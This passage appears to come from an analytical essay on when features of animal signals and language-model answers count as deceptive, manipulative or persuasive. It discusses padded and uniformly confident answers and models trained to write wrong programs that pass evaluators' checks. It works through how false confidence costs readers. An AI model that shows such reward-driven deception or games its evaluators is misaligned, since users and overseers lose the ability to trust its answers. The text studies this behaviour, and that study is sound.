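A feature is functionally deceptive if it leads the receiver to treat something false as true and selection or training favored it for that effect. If it misleads the receiver but was not favored for doing so, the falsehood is an error. A feature is manipulative if it conveys nothing false but the receiver would respond differently after learning how it works. Anything else that changes a belief or a choice is ordinary persuasion. The categories can overlap, since a deceptive answer may also use pressure or flattery.

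An influence should count as surviving disclosure only if people who know about it would endorse their response, because a response can persist even when people wouldn't endorse it. In one experiment described earlier, warning labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much its advice influenced them. Disclosure isn't possible with animals, so the nearest equivalent is whether they still respond to a signal, such as a fish's tail band, when they can tell it from whatever it resembles.

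| Case | Takes something as so? | False? | Rewarded for that effect? | Survives disclosure? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog's call with an added chuck | At most, that a male is there | No | Yes | Probably | Persuasion |
| Fish's tail band before resistance | Yes, that it is food | Yes | Probably | No | Deceptive |
| Fish's tail band after resistance | Perhaps, that the male is in good condition | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Persuasion, if the band is honest |
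| Padded answer | Often, that it is thorough | Yes, if the extra text adds nothing | Probably, where raters preferred length | No | Deceptive if length passes for thoroughness |
| Uncalibrated confident answer | Yes, that it is as reliable as it sounds | Yes, across many answers | Yes, where training rewarded certainty | No | Deceptive |
| Polished wrong answer | Yes, that the claim is right | Yes | Depends on the training | No | Deceptive or an error |
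| Clear, correct answer | Yes, that the claim is right | No | Yes | Yes | Persuasion |

The band on the fish's tail stopped being deceptive when females no longer mistook it for food, even though it still attracted them and may have looked the same. Classifying the later band as persuasion is provisional because the evidence that it is honest is incomplete.

Whether the padded answer is deceptive depends on the reader. Someone who takes its length as a sign of careful work has a false belief about it, but a reader who notices the padding and reads on has only lost time.

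A polished wrong answer is the hardest case to classify because right answers can be polished too. If evaluators rewarded good prose and the model happened to get a fact wrong, the polish made an ordinary error more convincing, but training didn't reward the model for conveying something false. The case for deception is stronger if the model was rewarded for mistakes that evaluators missed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, training led the model to write wrong programs that passed the simple checks people use.

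Whether a feature is deceptive can also depend on who the receiver is. Chen and colleagues allow the receiver to be an automated evaluator, so a feature could deceive a reward model without deceiving the reader. If an answer got a high score because it had triple spaces between words, the score would be inaccurate, but the reader would see only odd spacing. This might count as deceiving the reward model under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but probably not under Artiga and Paternotte's, because triple spaces don't copy any feature of a good answer.

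### What false confidence costs the reader

None of the definitions above requires the receiver to suffer a loss, so whether an answer is deceptive and how much harm it does are separate matters. A small example shows how the harm can be worked out. Suppose a model writes half its answers confidently and gets 90% of those right. It hedges the other half and gets 60% of those right. Acting on a right answer gains the reader 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and not acting scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth on average:

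p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 80%. A confident answer is therefore worth +0.5 and a hedged one −1, so the reader should act on the confident answers and ignore the others. Since only half the answers are confident, the average over all answers is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = +0.25

Now suppose that training removes every hedge but leaves accuracy unchanged. All the answers sound confident, and 75% of them are right. A reader who continues to act on confident answers now averages 5 × 0.75 − 4 = −0.25, a loss instead of the earlier gain.

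The change can also be partial:

| Share of hedged answers that become confident | Accuracy of confident answers | Reader's average per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | +0.25 |
| A quarter | 84% | +0.125 |
| Half | 80% | 0 |
| All | 75% | −0.25 |

Font similarly argues that deceptive copies of an honest animal signal work while they are rare compared with the original, because responding to the signal still benefits the receiver on average. Here, evaluators stop benefiting from responding to confidence when half the hedged answers have become confident.

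False confidence harms cautious readers as well as trusting ones. A reader who noticed the change could avoid the loss by no longer acting on the model's answers, but the average would then be zero instead of +0.25, because the reader couldn't pick out the answers that are 90% reliable.

How much removing the hedges matters depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. If it lost only 1 point, even hedged answers would be worth +0.2 points on average, so the best policy would be to act on every answer, and removing the hedges would not harm a reader who already did. If a wrong answer lost more than 9 points, even the honest confident answers would not be worth acting on. With these accuracies, hedging helps a reader choose which answers to act on when the loss is between 1.5 and 9 points. Outside that range, the confident tone could still be deceptive, but it would not change what a sensible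 reader does.

With an 80% threshold, the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose would reward a model most for answering only when acting on the answer would benefit this reader.

### Does the functional definition call too much deceptive?

Preference training rewards whole answers, so one could say that any false statement in a highly rated answer benefited the model. Almost every mistake that evaluators miss would then count as deception.

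A model may invent a reference once because it lacks the real one, and a user may happen to like the answer. Chen and colleagues try to avoid counting errors with such accidental benefits as deception by requiring a pattern. They suggest three signs that a false statement works as deception: it becomes more common when it benefits the model more, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do.

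Taylor and Bergen's games offer one way to look for such a pattern, because in some rounds the other player chose first and the model's message could not affect that choice. A model that misrepresents its choice less often in those rounds is responding to whether deception could benefit it. But a feature can be deceptive without changing with the situation. A male fish has a yellow band even when no female is near, and a language model may use the same confident tone whether or not anyone will rate the answer.

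For a fixed habit like that, a better test is to change the reward and train again. If the feature becomes rarer when its effect on evaluators is no longer rewarded, the old reward was probably maintaining it. When Wen and colleagues did something close to this by rewarding only correct outputs, the number of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This comparison takes far more work than reading a transcript, and it can't show whether any single false answer was deceptive or just wrong.

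The definition also includes white lies, which most people would forgive, because Kenton and colleagues want to know whether an AI's statements are true even when a false one would be kind. Fiction is easier to exclude because readers who know they are reading a story don't believe its events happened.

A critic could still object that "deception" is an accusation, and that a system without intentions can't deserve one. This is partly a dispute about a word, since "misleading because training rewarded it" would mean much the same. The functional sense of "deception" is useful because it suggests a remedy. If training rewards creating a false impression, developers have to change what they reward, and giving the model more facts may not be enough.

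### Can a tone of voice be false?

The verdict on confident answers faces a different objection, that a confident tone makes no claim and so has no content that could be false. "The capital is Lomé" and "I think the capital is Lomé" name the same city. The first sounds more certain, but it doesn't state how certain the speaker is.

Artiga and Paternotte's account suggests a reply, because it places the falsehood in the receiver's representation. A bird can represent a stick insect as a twig even though the insect makes no claim to be one. Similarly, people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment who trusted plainly worded answers seem to have taken the plain wording to mean the answers were reliable.

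A reader may take a degree of confidence from the tone rather than a simple belief. Artiga and Paternotte briefly consider a similar case, in which a false weather forecast makes someone more confident of rain without making them believe it will rain. They suggest that deception may require only making a false representation more probable, but they leave the details open.

It is hard to call the confidence of a single answer false, because even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong. We can detect miscalibration only by checking many answers, or by comparing the confidence an answer expresses with the model's internal probability, where that is reliable. The deception is therefore in the model's habit of sounding equally sure of everything.

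The objection is stronger for other features of style. Readers have no settled reason to think an answer with emoji or headings is more likely to be right, and some may just find it more pleasant. If the feature doesn't lead them to believe anything, it can't deceive them, even if it wins votes. It might still be manipulative if they would disown their vote on learning how much the feature had influenced it, but readers who just like emoji have no reason to disown theirs.
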